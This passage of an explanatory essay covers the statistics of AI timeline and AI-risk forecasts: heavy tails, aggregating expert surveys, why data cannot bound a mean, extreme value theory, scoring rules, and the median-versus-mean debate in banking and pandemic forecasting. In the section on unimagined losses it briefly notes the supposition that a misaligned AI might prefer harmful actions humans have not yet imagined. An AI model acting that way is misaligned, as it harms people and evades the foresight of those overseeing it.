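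Forecasters still use judgement to set the size of the remaining tail. In the same update, Brendan Halstead thought the model's nearly 90% chance of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2035 was too high, and lowered it to 80%. This almost doubled the probability of it not arriving by then, and the remaining 20% includes both arrival in 2036 and no arrival at all.

One way to get a finite mean is to average only over the futures in which the AI arrives. This average gives the expected date if the AI comes at all, which is different from how long we should expect to wait. It can even get earlier when a forecaster becomes more pessimistic about AI progress. For example, the forecast with α = 2 has a mean date of 2048.8. If the forecaster decides that the AI will never arrive in the latest 5% of outcomes, the mean date conditional on arrival falls to 2041.2, because the slowest cases no longer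 count. A restricted mean avoids this problem by counting every wait beyond a fixed horizon as equal to that horizon.

Conditional medians should be read with the same care. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance. The conditional forecast had a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

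These answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% at the conditional forecast's 62.5th percentile, around 2057 if we interpolate between 2050 and 2065. These calculations treat the panel's medians as one person's views, which is only roughly right. The other 20% covers every date from 2100 onwards as well as never, so the answers don't determine an unconditional mean.

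### Averaging the dates that researchers gave

A survey adds another layer of averaging because its organizers have to combine hundreds of respondents' forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the largest survey of this kind. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues responded, about 15% of those contacted.

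The survey had two questions about full automation. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". Others forecast when machines would be able to do this for every occupation, which it called "full automation of labor". Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The analysis used 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations.

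Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. The researchers asked a random half how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. They asked the other half for the probability within 10, 20 and 50 years, or 10, 20 and 40 years for the question about tasks.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw answers. The table gives the number of years that respondents in the first half named.

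| Question | Mean | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 41 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 1,310 | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| All tasks, 90% chance | 457,000 | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 508,000 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 784,000 | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| All occupations, 90% chance | 1,010,000 | 35 | 100 | 500 |

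The median estimate for an even chance of automating all occupations is 70 years, while the mean is about 784,000 years, longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. Probably nobody in the survey forecast anything like that mean. Grace and colleagues replaced answers of "never" or "infinity" with 100,000,000 years. If half of the 774 people received this version of the question, there were about 387 answers. A single "never" would then add about 258,000 years to the mean, and three would add about 775,000.

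The means for 10%, 50% and 90% are close to what two, three and four such answers would produce. If Adamczewski's averages include these replacements, as the match suggests, the mean depends almost entirely on how many people wrote "never" and on the number that the researchers substituted for it while cleaning the data. With a replacement value of one million years, the same three people would have added about 7,750 years to the mean instead of 775,000. For the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues had instead replaced "never" with the largest number that any other respondent gave. The median would be 70 years under any of these rules.

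The mean can mislead even when nobody writes "never". The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all tasks is 1,310 years, which is too low to include even one answer of 100,000,000. That is still 65 times the median and far above the 85th percentile of 50 years. Adamczewski explains that extremely large answers inevitably dominate an average of years because the answers have no upper limit. A combined curve made by averaging the years people named for each probability would make even a small chance of full automation seem essentially infinitely far in the future.

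### Averaging probabilities instead

The alternative is to pick a year and average the probabilities that people give for arrival by then. A probability lies between 0% and 100%, so one person among n can change the average by at most 1/n.

Suppose 99 forecasters each give a milestone an even chance of arriving within 20 years, and one forecaster's median is a million years. The average of the 100 medians is about 10,000 years. If the hundredth forecaster gives practically no chance of arrival within 20 years, the average probability for that date is about 49.5%, compared with 50% if all 100 had agreed. Replacing that forecaster's million years with a billion, or with "never", would not change this average probability.

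In the half of the survey that asked for probabilities by fixed years, respondents gave a mean chance of 25% and a median of 10% for full automation of occupations within 50 years. These answers are also skewed, but their mean is usable.

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a standard curve for quantities that can't be negative, to each respondent's three points. They then average the probabilities from these curves. Their headline results are the years when the average reaches 50%, which are 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

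The date taken from the averaged curve is protected from the tail partly because it is a percentile. The curve's mean would equal the average of the respondents' means, so a single respondent who thought automation might never happen would make it infinite again. Later percentiles are also more sensitive than the median to respondents who expect very long waits. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the curve for occupations reached 50% in 2110, close to the published figure, but didn't reach 80% until 2843.

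Averaging probabilities also has a drawback, because differences between small probabilities barely affect the result. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters who say 1% and 10%, for an average of 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, a tenth as likely, the average only falls to 5.05%. Some researchers prefer to average odds geometrically, which gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second.

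The geometric method fails on the survey because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and one such value can push the whole average to 0% or 100%. Capping the probabilities, for example at 1% and 99%, would prevent this, but Adamczewski considers it unsuitable for a headline result because the choice of cap is highly subjective and greatly affects the answer. He found that the ordinary average of probabilities roughly matches the geometric method with caps at 10% and 90%, which he considers extreme. Averaging probabilities therefore limits the tail's effect by giving very little weight to strong opinions, including any that are well founded.

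Adamczewski instead takes the median response for each year, which gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. He chose the median mainly for this convenience, and has very low confidence that it improves on the average. The median also produces a more concentrated forecast. For the automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100, responses cluster near 0% and near 100%, and no single number in the middle describes them well.

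Adamczewski also tested the choice of the gamma distribution. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fit removed nearly all of a 10% tail that would have added at least 15 years to that person's mean wait. He judges that more than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor.

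Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point, tried other standard families such as the Weibull, and changed how he measured the quality of a fit. None of this had much effect on the combined curve. He writes that he doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable. The limits on probabilities probably also help explain it. If 15% of the individual curves are wrong by ten percentage points at some date, the average is wrong by at most 1.5 points. The choice of family can still matter for a mean date, because the mean depends on how each curve continues beyond the respondent's last point, and forcing a curve through three points doesn't determine that.

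The wording of the question had a much larger effect on the combined curve. The published medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations are 69 years apart, although an AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after several others about specific jobs. The choice between asking about fixed years and fixed probabilities also moved the date by which AI had an even chance of being able to do all tasks from 34 years away to 17.

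Adamczewski combines the two wordings with equal weight, because separate results make it easier for readers to choose whichever fits their preconceptions. Of seven papers he found that cited either result, six gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations. With the median response and the flexible curves, the combined forecast is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of the responses put the chance by 2103 below 25%. He recommends quoting two dates, such as those for 20% and 80%, instead of a single median year, to emphasise that the forecast is a probability distribution.

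## Can evidence settle what the tail looks like?

Lifland's three percentiles are compatible with a mean date of 2044, 2102 or no finite mean, depending on the shape of the last 10% of the distribution. More evidence can narrow this range of means only in combination with an assumption about the tail, as statisticians proved in 1956.

### Why data alone can't pin down a mean

Suppose we have 100 observations of some quantity, all between 0 and 50, with an average of 10. If the quantity also had a 0.1% chance of being a million, its mean would be about 1,000 higher, but 100 observations would still miss the million about 90% of the time (0.999^100). Our data are therefore only weak evidence against that possibility. A sample of 10,000 observations would almost certainly include a million if its chance were 0.1%. But the quantity could instead have a 0.001% chance of being 100 million, which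 would also raise the mean by about 1,000, and 10,000 observations would miss that about 90% of the time.

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, turned this into a theorem about confidence intervals. A method for calculating 95% confidence intervals is valid if its intervals contain the true mean at least 95% of the time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof that no method can be valid for every distribution with a finite mean and still be informative:

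1. Take any distribution with a finite mean, say 10, and any other number, say a million.
2. Move a tiny probability ε to a value so remote that the new mean is exactly a million.
3. A sample of n observations from the new distribution misses the remote value with a probability of at least 1 − nε. Such a sample looks just like one from the original distribution.
4. A valid method must include a million at least 95% of the time when the data come from the new distribution, since that is now the true mean. It can rarely tell the two distributions apart, so it must also include a million at least 95% − nε of the time when the data come from the original.
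5. We can make ε as small as we like, which leaves 95%.

The same argument works for any other number in place of a million, so a valid interval contains any given number at least 95% of the time. Its expected length is therefore infinite.

Tests of the mean have the same problem. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) explains that a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time will also detect a real difference at most 5% of the time. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a difference at random 5% of the time.

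The confidence intervals that researchers routinely calculate for means become accurate for any fixed distribution with a finite variance if the sample is large enough. But how large it must be depends on the distribution, which the researcher doesn't know. The lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* show how to construct, for any sample size, a distribution for which the standard t-test fails. With 100 observations, for example, the quantity could be 0.001 with a probability of 99.9% and −0.999 otherwise, so that its true mean is exactly zero. About 90% of samples would contain only the value 0.001. Because these samples show no variation, a t-test on them leads to the false conclusion that the mean is above zero.

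Assuming only that the variance is finite doesn't help either, because the theorem still holds for the class of all distributions with finite variance. The forecaster has to assume a specific limit, such as a standard deviation below 50 years. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) states that estimating the mean is provably impossible without a known upper limit on the variance or a similar measure of spread.

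### Data can support a minimum

The theorem allows one-sided claims. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, showed that data can support a lower limit but not an upper one for some features of a distribution, such as its number of peaks. We can be 95% confident that a distribution has at least three peaks, but we can't rule out others too small for the sample to reveal.

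Without a further assumption, a sample can give a lower limit on the mean of a quantity that can't be negative, but no upper limit. The course notes *Lower confidence bounds for the mean via Markov's Inequality* derive a simple lower limit: with 95% confidence, the mean is at least 5% of the sample average. A better method moves as much probability to zero as sampling error could plausibly justify. With 100 observations that is √(ln 20 / 200), or about 12%, so we replace the highest 12% of the observations with zeros and take the average. This lower limit is safe because it ignores the tail.

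Lifland's percentiles had the same asymmetry, since they implied a mean date of 2035 or later but set no upper limit on it. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) lists other quantities that data can't limit from above, including the top of a distribution's range and the gap between its mean and its median. A forecaster therefore can't show from data alone that this gap is small enough to ignore.

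### Simulated data

A Monte Carlo model can produce millions of observations, but it generates them all from the modeller's own assumptions. Extra runs reduce simulation error, which is the difference between the average of the runs and the mean that the assumptions imply. They do not reduce assumption error, which is the difference between that implied mean and the one that correct assumptions would give.

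When the tail is heavy, the average over a model's runs converges slowly. For a Pareto tail with α between 1 and 2, the typical error in the average of n runs shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/α)). Making the average ten times as accurate therefore takes 10^(α/(α − 1)) times as many runs.

| Tail | Extra runs needed for ten times the accuracy |
|---|---|
| Finite variance | 100 times as many |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1,000 times as many |
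| Pareto, α = 1.2 | a million times as many |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 10^11 times as many |

Suppose a modeller has done 10,000 runs with α = 1.1 and wants one more correct digit in the mean. At a million runs a second, getting it would take about 32 years. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) proposes measuring how fat a tail is by how much additional data would be needed to steady the observed mean.

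Until then the average will usually be too low, for the same reason that Taleb and Douady's simulations understated the tail share.

The modeller can often avoid simulation error by calculating the tail's contribution with a formula, but this doesn't remove assumption error. For example, changing α from 1.1 to 1.2 cuts the mean of a Pareto wait with a one-year minimum from 11 years to 6.

### Where evidence about the tail might come from

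One option is to ask experts for more extreme percentiles. Suppose an expert puts the 99th percentile of a wait at 100 years. If we also assume a Pareto tail, one more answer determines α:

α = ln 10 / ln(99.9th percentile ÷ 99th percentile)

If the expert puts the 99.9th percentile at 500 years, α is 1.43 and the last 1% of outcomes adds 3.3 years to the mean. At 800 years, α is 1.11 and the last 1% adds about 10 years. At 1,000 years, α is 1 and the mean is infinite. It is hard to see how anyone could have good grounds for choosing 500 years over 1,000. The two percentiles also don't establish that the tail is Pareto, since they would fit a distribution that ends just past the higher one. If an expert knows of a mechanism that limits the tail, that mechanism is the evidence, and it would be better to ask about it directly.

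Past trends are better evidence about the middle of a forecast than about its tail. If an event hasn't happened in n years, and its annual chance is constant, we can be 95% confident that this chance is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 26% after ten years and 3% after a hundred. So even a century without a trillion-dollar AI disaster would be compatible with expected losses of $30 billion a year from such disasters. We would also have learned nothing about whether such a disaster would cost $1 trillion or $50 trillion. And the annual chance is unlikely to be constant when developers release more capable systems every few months.

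Records can also omit outcomes systematically. For example, a list of how long inventions took includes only things that were eventually invented. Wang, Oliveira and Gouleakis (2026), in *Mean Testing under Truncation beyond Gaussian*, study data missing an unknown part of the distribution that has probability up to ε. If we know only the standard deviation, the missing part can shift the mean by up to 2√ε standard deviations. With 1% missing, the shift can be up to a fifth of a standard deviation, or 100 years for a wait whose standard deviation is 500 years. Wang and colleagues prove that differences in the mean below a threshold of this order are undetectable even with infinite data, because additional data would have the same gap.

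### Extreme value theory

Engineers and insurers do estimate tails from data, for instance when they need to know how high a sea wall should be. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with very large or very small values. In the 1970s August Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands proved its central result about values above a threshold. For a wide class of distributions, once the threshold u is high enough, the excess over it follows approximately one family of curves:

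P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

Here, s sets the scale, and ξ, the extreme value index, sets the shape. If ξ is negative, the tail has an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. If ξ is positive, the tail is Pareto with α = 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

Extreme value theory gets around Bahadur and Savage's result only by adding assumptions. The observations must come from a single distribution that doesn't change over time, and they can't depend on each other too strongly. The tail must also settle into a regular shape below the largest values in the data. A 0.001% chance of 100 million, added to an otherwise ordinary distribution, violates that last condition without leaving any sign in the sample. The theory extends the pattern of the largest observations, but we have to decide whether that pattern continues.

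Estimating the tail's shape parameter, ξ, also takes a lot of data. With k observations above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. If we had 50 such observations and estimated ξ at 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.23 to 1.17. That range includes both tails with a finite variance and tails with an infinite mean. If the threshold is the 99th percentile, getting 50 observations above it takes about 5,000 in total.

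The theory might eventually be useful for frequent harms, such as fraud or cyberattack losses involving AI, although the tail could change as AI changes. It can't help predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, because that will happen at most once.

### Keeping score

We could also check forecasters' records. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known, and the rule is proper if forecasters do best on average by reporting their real beliefs. If forecasters with realistic tails scored better over time, we could learn whose tails to trust.

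Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that scoring functions can't assess features such as the extreme value index, ξ. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) explains that, for these features, a mixture of two distributions in any proportion takes the larger of their two values. Suppose one forecast has an upper end of 100 years and another has an upper end of 10,000. A mixture of 99.9999% of the first and 0.0001% of the second has an upper end of 10,000 years, but its expected score is practically the same as the first forecast's. A forecast can therefore be completely wrong about the upper end, or about ξ, and still score almost as well as a perfect one.

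Percentiles are easier to check, because we can count how often outcomes exceed them. If a forecaster's stated 99th percentiles are really 97th percentiles, outcomes will exceed them three times as often as they should. Over 100 independent forecasts, the chance of seeing no exceedances is then about 5% (0.97^100), compared with 37% (0.99^100) for a forecaster whose 99th percentiles are correct. Seeing none is therefore fairly good evidence for correct percentiles over ones with this fault, with a likelihood ratio of nearly eight to one. Three or more exceedances would suggest the fault, but rejecting every forecaster with that many would miss 42% of those with the fault and reject 8% of the correct ones.

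Even this test is difficult to apply to AI forecasts. A hundred forecasts about AI milestones aren't independent, since one slowdown in the growth of computing power could delay all of them. If a forecaster's 99th percentile for some milestone is a century away, we would have to wait a century to find out that the outcome exceeded it. Passing the test would also confirm only the position of the 99th percentile. Two forecasters who agree on that percentile would expect the same number of exceedances, even if one uses α = 1.5 beyond it and the other uses α = 1.1.

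### When a limit is close enough

The obvious objection to all this is that Bahadur and Savage allow absurd distributions. Nobody measuring human height worries about a 0.1% chance of meeting someone a million metres tall, because biology excludes it. Many of the quantities in AI forecasts have real limits too. AI can't do more than 100% of tasks, a disaster can't kill more people than are alive, and an insurer's loss on a policy stops at the amount in the contract. With a known range, the theorem no longer applies. The interval in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* for an average of n observations is then

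sample average ± range × √(ln 40 / 2n)

at 95% confidence. For 100 observations the margin is about 14% of the range. That is 14 years if waits can't exceed a century, and 136 years if they can't exceed a millennium.

A similar calculation works for a forecast without data. Suppose we accept a forecast up to some percentile with value q, leaving a probability p beyond it, and we know that the outcome can't exceed B. Everything beyond q then lies between q and B, so the choice of tail shape can change the mean by at most

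p × (B − q)

The table applies this to some illustrative forecasts, all with p = 1%.

| Quantity | 99th percentile | Upper limit | Most that the tail's shape can change the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks AI can do | 80% | 100%, by definition | 0.2 percentage points |
| Insurer's loss on one policy | $2 million | $5 million, by contract | $30,000 |
| Deaths in an AI disaster | 1 million | 8 billion, roughly everyone alive | 80 million |
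| Wait for an AI milestone | 100 years | a billion years, very roughly how long Earth stays habitable | 10 million years |

All four limits are real and make the mean finite. In the first two rows, they also make it steady. In the third, the mean could be eighty times the 99th percentile, and the limit on the wait has no practical use. Physical limits on economic output tend to be similarly distant, as does Forethought's ceiling on software when we measure it as a multiplier.

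Knowledge of a mechanism can constrain the mean more than a distant limit can. Suppose that as long as nobody has built an Automated Coder, there is always at least a 1% chance a year that somebody will. The tail is then no heavier than an exponential one, and the expected further wait from any date is at most 100 years. In Lifland's forecast, the last 10% would then contribute at most 0.1 × (59 + 100), or about 16 years, to the mean, putting the mean date between 2043 and 2053. Without a constraint on the tail, that range has no upper end, and people can debate whether the 1% minimum is justified.

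This argument is weak because it assumes that the minimum chance holds even in the futures that make up the tail. If nobody has built an Automated Coder by 2085, something has probably gone wrong, such as a permanent ban, a collapse of the industry or an obstacle that nobody foresaw. A 1% annual chance might then be far too high. Lowering the minimum to 0.1% moves the latest possible mean date from 2053 to 2143. Mechanisms that suggest a tail family have the same weakness. Multiplying many independent factors is a good reason to expect a lognormal distribution, but only while those factors keep multiplying independently.

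We can also put a probability on each possible tail. This always produces an answer, but the answer depends on the probabilities we started with, as climate economists found with their prior beliefs about scale. How much this matters depends on whether we have a positive reason to exclude remote outcomes, as we do for human height. But serious people often expect remote outcomes for the date of a technology that may never arrive, or for the damage it might do.

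### Losses that nobody has imagined

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for catastrophic losses from AI. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have been observed, those that have been imagined but not observed, and those that have been neither observed nor anticipated, which it labels *solus Deus scit* ("God alone knows"). Total risk is the sum of the risks from all three groups.

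They propose moving events out of the last group by imagining them systematically. One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and what it would cost. The teams then repeat the exercise with new scenarios. The proposal is modelled on a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

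The resulting estimate of expected annual loss is the sum of each observed or imagined catastrophe's frequency times its average cost. Someone who looks only at history will usually get a lower figure. An imagined catastrophe that would happen once in 200 years and cost $100 billion adds $500 million a year. Under the paper's formula, an analyst who doesn't speculate and would capture only 20% of that risk by chance underestimates the expected loss by $400 million a year.

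Carpenter and colleagues leave the unanticipated group out of the estimate and treat it as exogenous, meaning that the model takes it as given and doesn't try to explain or measure it. They argue that the group doesn't affect the comparison between analysts who speculate and analysts who don't, since no analyst can detect these events. That is right, but the mean of total losses still includes the group. They acknowledge that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what remains. They also point out that a misaligned AI might prefer harmful actions that humans haven't yet imagined, in which case the unanticipated group would be more dangerous than its share of past surprises suggests.

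For the events it does include, the model assumes a finite average loss before any underwriter has estimated one. Its proofs also use a moment-generating function, which in its usual form requires a tail at least as thin as an exponential one. This requirement excludes lognormal and Pareto losses, although the paper cites other work that extends such models to more extreme cases.

If the underwriters' figures are accurate, the estimate is a lower limit on expected losses, because catastrophes nobody imagined can only add to them. Donoho's result would lead us to expect only this kind of limit. But this one depends on judgement as well as data, and Carpenter and colleagues note that underwriters who price a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't check their estimates against reality. If they overestimate the imagined catastrophes by more than the unimagined ones would add, the total will be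 too high, and there is no record of losses that could reveal the error.

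## Is the median a safer headline?

If no evidence can settle how the last few percent of a forecast's probability is distributed, forecasters could lead with the median, which doesn't depend on it. The median has a sound statistical basis, but it can hide large risks, and it can move by years when a modeller changes an assumption unrelated to the tail.

### What the median gets right

The median of Lifland's December 2025 forecast was the same under every choice of tail. A median also stays finite when the forecast event has some chance of never happening, as long as that chance is below one half, while any such chance makes the mean infinite.

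Whether the median is the best single forecast depends on how we penalise errors. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the standard result that the median minimises expected absolute error and the mean minimises expected squared error. Raising a forecast by one day adds a day of absolute error for every outcome below it and removes a day for every outcome above it. Raising it therefore reduces the expected error until half the probability lies on each side, however far away the outcomes are. Squared error gives distant outcomes more weight, and the mean is the forecast that balances them.

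In the earlier example of ten outcomes, with the slowest at 300 years, the two forecasts score as follows.

| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years (median) | 33 | 8,666 |
| 36 years (mean) | 53 | 7,766 |

Gneiting shows how misleading a mismatch between forecast and error measure can be. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. A statistician knew the true distribution and always forecast its mean, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist beat the statistician on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist won on error relative to the forecast. The statistician won only on squared error. A fourth forecaster, who also knew the true distribution but forecast its median, had an average absolute error of 0.86.

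He concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should say in advance either how they will score it or which summary they want. People asked simply for their "best prediction", or for their AI timeline, may give a mean, a median or something else.

A summary is elicitable if some scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report it truthfully. The mean and the median are both elicitable, so this property doesn't favour either of them. But the rules that work for the median are more flexible. We can replace years with any steadily increasing function of years, g, and score the forecast x against the outcome y by

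|g(x) − g(y)|

The median is still the best forecast if we measure absolute error on a scale g(t) instead of in years, where t is the number of years and g is any increasing function. Changing the scale helps when the mean is infinite, because every forecast's expected absolute error in years is then infinite too. With g(t) = t/(t + 10), for example, "never" counts as 1 and all scores lie between 0 and 1.

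For the same reason, the median stays consistent when a forecast is expressed in different units, so the median of a logarithm is the logarithm of the median. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away and progress is equally likely to run at 1, 2 or 10 doublings a year. The waits are then 10, 5 and 1 years. The median speed of 2 doublings a year gives the median wait of 5 years. The mean speed of 4.3 doublings a year gives a wait of 2.3 years, but the mean wait is 5.3 years.

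### Medians don't add up

That convenience applies only when changing one quantity at a time. Unlike means, medians generally don't add up across the parts of a forecast. Suppose an AI project has ten stages, completed one after another, and each takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one year. The median for each stage is 0.69 years, so adding the medians gives 6.9 years. But the median for the whole project is 9.7 years, close to the mean of 10, because at least a few of the ten stages will usually be slow.

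A modeller therefore can't find the median forecast by setting every input to its median and running the model once. The AI Futures Project reports that this sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of its Monte Carlo runs. In early 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers reported that the group had pushed its forecast back, but they had compared the year the group previously considered most likely with the new model's date at median inputs. Those two dates could differ even if the forecasters' views hadn't changed.

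The median can hide a large risk of loss. A 40% chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster, with no loss otherwise, has a mean loss of $400 billion and a median of zero. The median would also be zero if the chance were 1% or 49%. Adding medians can also understate the total risk. If ten companies each have an independent 40% chance of losing $1 billion, each company's median loss is zero, so the medians add up to zero, but the median of their combined loss is $4 billion.

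Reporting a higher percentile partly fixes this. The 99th percentile would reflect the 40% chance of disaster, but not a 0.5% chance. A long debate about banks dealt with how far such a fix can go.

### The same dispute in banking

Regulators require banks to hold capital against trading losses, and they need one number to set the amount. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a percentile of the loss distribution, so a bank's loss has a 1% chance of exceeding its 99% VaR. Like a median, VaR doesn't depend on how large the worst losses are. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond such a percentile, so it does depend on their size, as a mean does.

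Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, tested value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall on 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives. The 99% VaR was $8.9 million and the expected shortfall was $9.3 million. They then added one more scenario and varied the size of its loss. The effect on VaR had a limit, but the effect on expected shortfall kept growing in proportion to the added loss.

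The case against VaR was that it can penalise diversification. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing $1 million. The 95% VaR of each loan is zero, but the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is $1 million. Many economists want a risk measure to be subadditive, meaning that the measured risk of two combined portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Subadditivity is one of the four conditions for a coherent risk measure. Expected shortfall meets all four, while VaR fails subadditivity.

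Cont and colleagues proved that the usual risk measures, which are weighted averages of the percentiles of the loss distribution, cannot be both subadditive and robust. A subadditive measure must give each percentile at least as much weight as any milder one, and a robust measure must give the most extreme percentiles no weight. A measure that met both conditions would have to give every percentile zero weight, which is impossible for a weighted average.

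They also found that VaR is robust only if the analyst reads it directly from the data. If the analyst first fits a normal curve and takes the percentile from the curve, the effect of one extreme loss grows with its square, because the loss widens the whole curve. Fitted medians can have a milder form of this problem. Suppose we fit a lognormal to our ten outcomes by averaging their logarithms. The fitted median is 5.8 years when the slowest outcome is 30 years and 7.4 when it is 300, although the median of the outcomes themselves is 6 in both cases.

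The Bank for International Settlements (BIS)'s *Revised market risk framework* explains that weaknesses in the old market risk rules had left banks' trading books materially undercapitalised before the 2007–09 financial crisis. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall to capture tail risk better, in BIS's *Fundamental review of the trading book*. The final rules replaced the 99% VaR with a 97.5% expected shortfall.

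But VaR remained in use. Gneiting had shown that expected shortfall isn't elicitable, so no scoring rule for it alone rewards the truth, which makes it harder to check a bank's past forecasts against its actual losses. According to *In-depth introduction*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, regulators wanted to keep using VaR for those checks, which some people found odd. Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures* lists both measures for the current Basel rules, VaR for the European Union's insurance regime, and expected shortfall for Switzerland's.

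Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013), in *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords*, proposed a compromise called median shortfall, which is the median, instead of the mean, of the losses beyond a percentile. It is itself a higher percentile, so the 99% median shortfall is the 99.5% VaR. Part of their argument is that the law should require about the same capital from two banks with identical portfolios, even if the banks use different internal models, both acceptable to the regulator. They compare this with speed limits, which American states set near the 85th percentile of observed traffic speeds because officials can apply that rule consistently.

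The approved models can differ in their tails because, even in finance, data don't establish the tail's shape. Kou and colleagues report that 5,000 daily observations, about twenty years' worth, can't reliably distinguish a tail that falls exponentially from several that follow a power law. They compared four such models with the same mean and variance. At the 99.6% level, expected shortfall varied by 1.44 standard deviations between the models, while median shortfall varied less, but still by 0.75.

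Applying both measures to the last 10% of Lifland's December forecast gives a much larger contrast. The waits run from the start of 2026.

| Shape of the last 10% | Median wait within it | Mean wait within it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ending in 2100 | 66.5 years | 66.5 years |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 74 years | 88.5 years |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 83 years | 118 years |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 94 years | 177 years |
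| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 111 years | 649 years |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 118 years | infinite |

The median wait within the tail less than doubles from the top row to the bottom. It shows roughly how long the slow cases take without being dominated by the slowest of them, but it ignores everything beyond the 95th percentile of the full forecast.

Kou and Peng (2014) proved in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* that, under one set of economic axioms, the only elicitable risk measures are median shortfall, which is a percentile, and the mean. If we accept their axioms and want a number we can score, we have to choose one of these two.

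Percentiles have another weakness when people choose actions to improve them. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* finds that, in many simple problems, minimising VaR generally leads to choices that aren't robust, while minimising expected shortfall generally leads to robust ones. For example, a bank that wants a low 99% VaR could accept a 0.9% chance of a ruinous loss, because a loss that unlikely doesn't affect the 99% VaR. If the true probability is 1.1%, the VaR is the ruinous loss. An AI developer that had to keep its median loss low could likewise accept a 49% chance of disaster.

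The banking dispute doesn't fully apply to AI forecasting, because a regulator needs one number to set how much capital banks must hold, whereas an AI forecaster can usually publish several. But the argument for robustness seems stronger for AI, because forecasters have nothing like twenty years of daily data on AI catastrophes.

### Forecasting a pandemic

In 2020 John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. They cited forecasts that had greatly overestimated demand for hospital beds, and blamed the failure on poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and estimates that were too sensitive to small changes in the inputs.

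Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied that this was the wrong test. Epidemics grow by multiplication, and the distribution of their death tolls has such a heavy tail that no single number is a sensible forecast. So a point forecast that turns out too high is little evidence that the danger was small, and forecasters' failures are no reason to relax. They argued that managing such a risk means studying the extremes.

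Their objection applies to medians too. Suppose an outbreak that has already killed 1,000 people has a Pareto tail with α = 0.7. The median final toll is about 2,700 deaths, but there is a 1% chance of more than 700,000 and a 0.1% chance of more than 19 million. The mean is infinite unless the toll is capped at the world's population. A forecast of 2,700 would be the best under absolute error and would usually be closer than a forecast of a million, but a health minister who prepared for only 2,700 deaths would be making a serious mistake.

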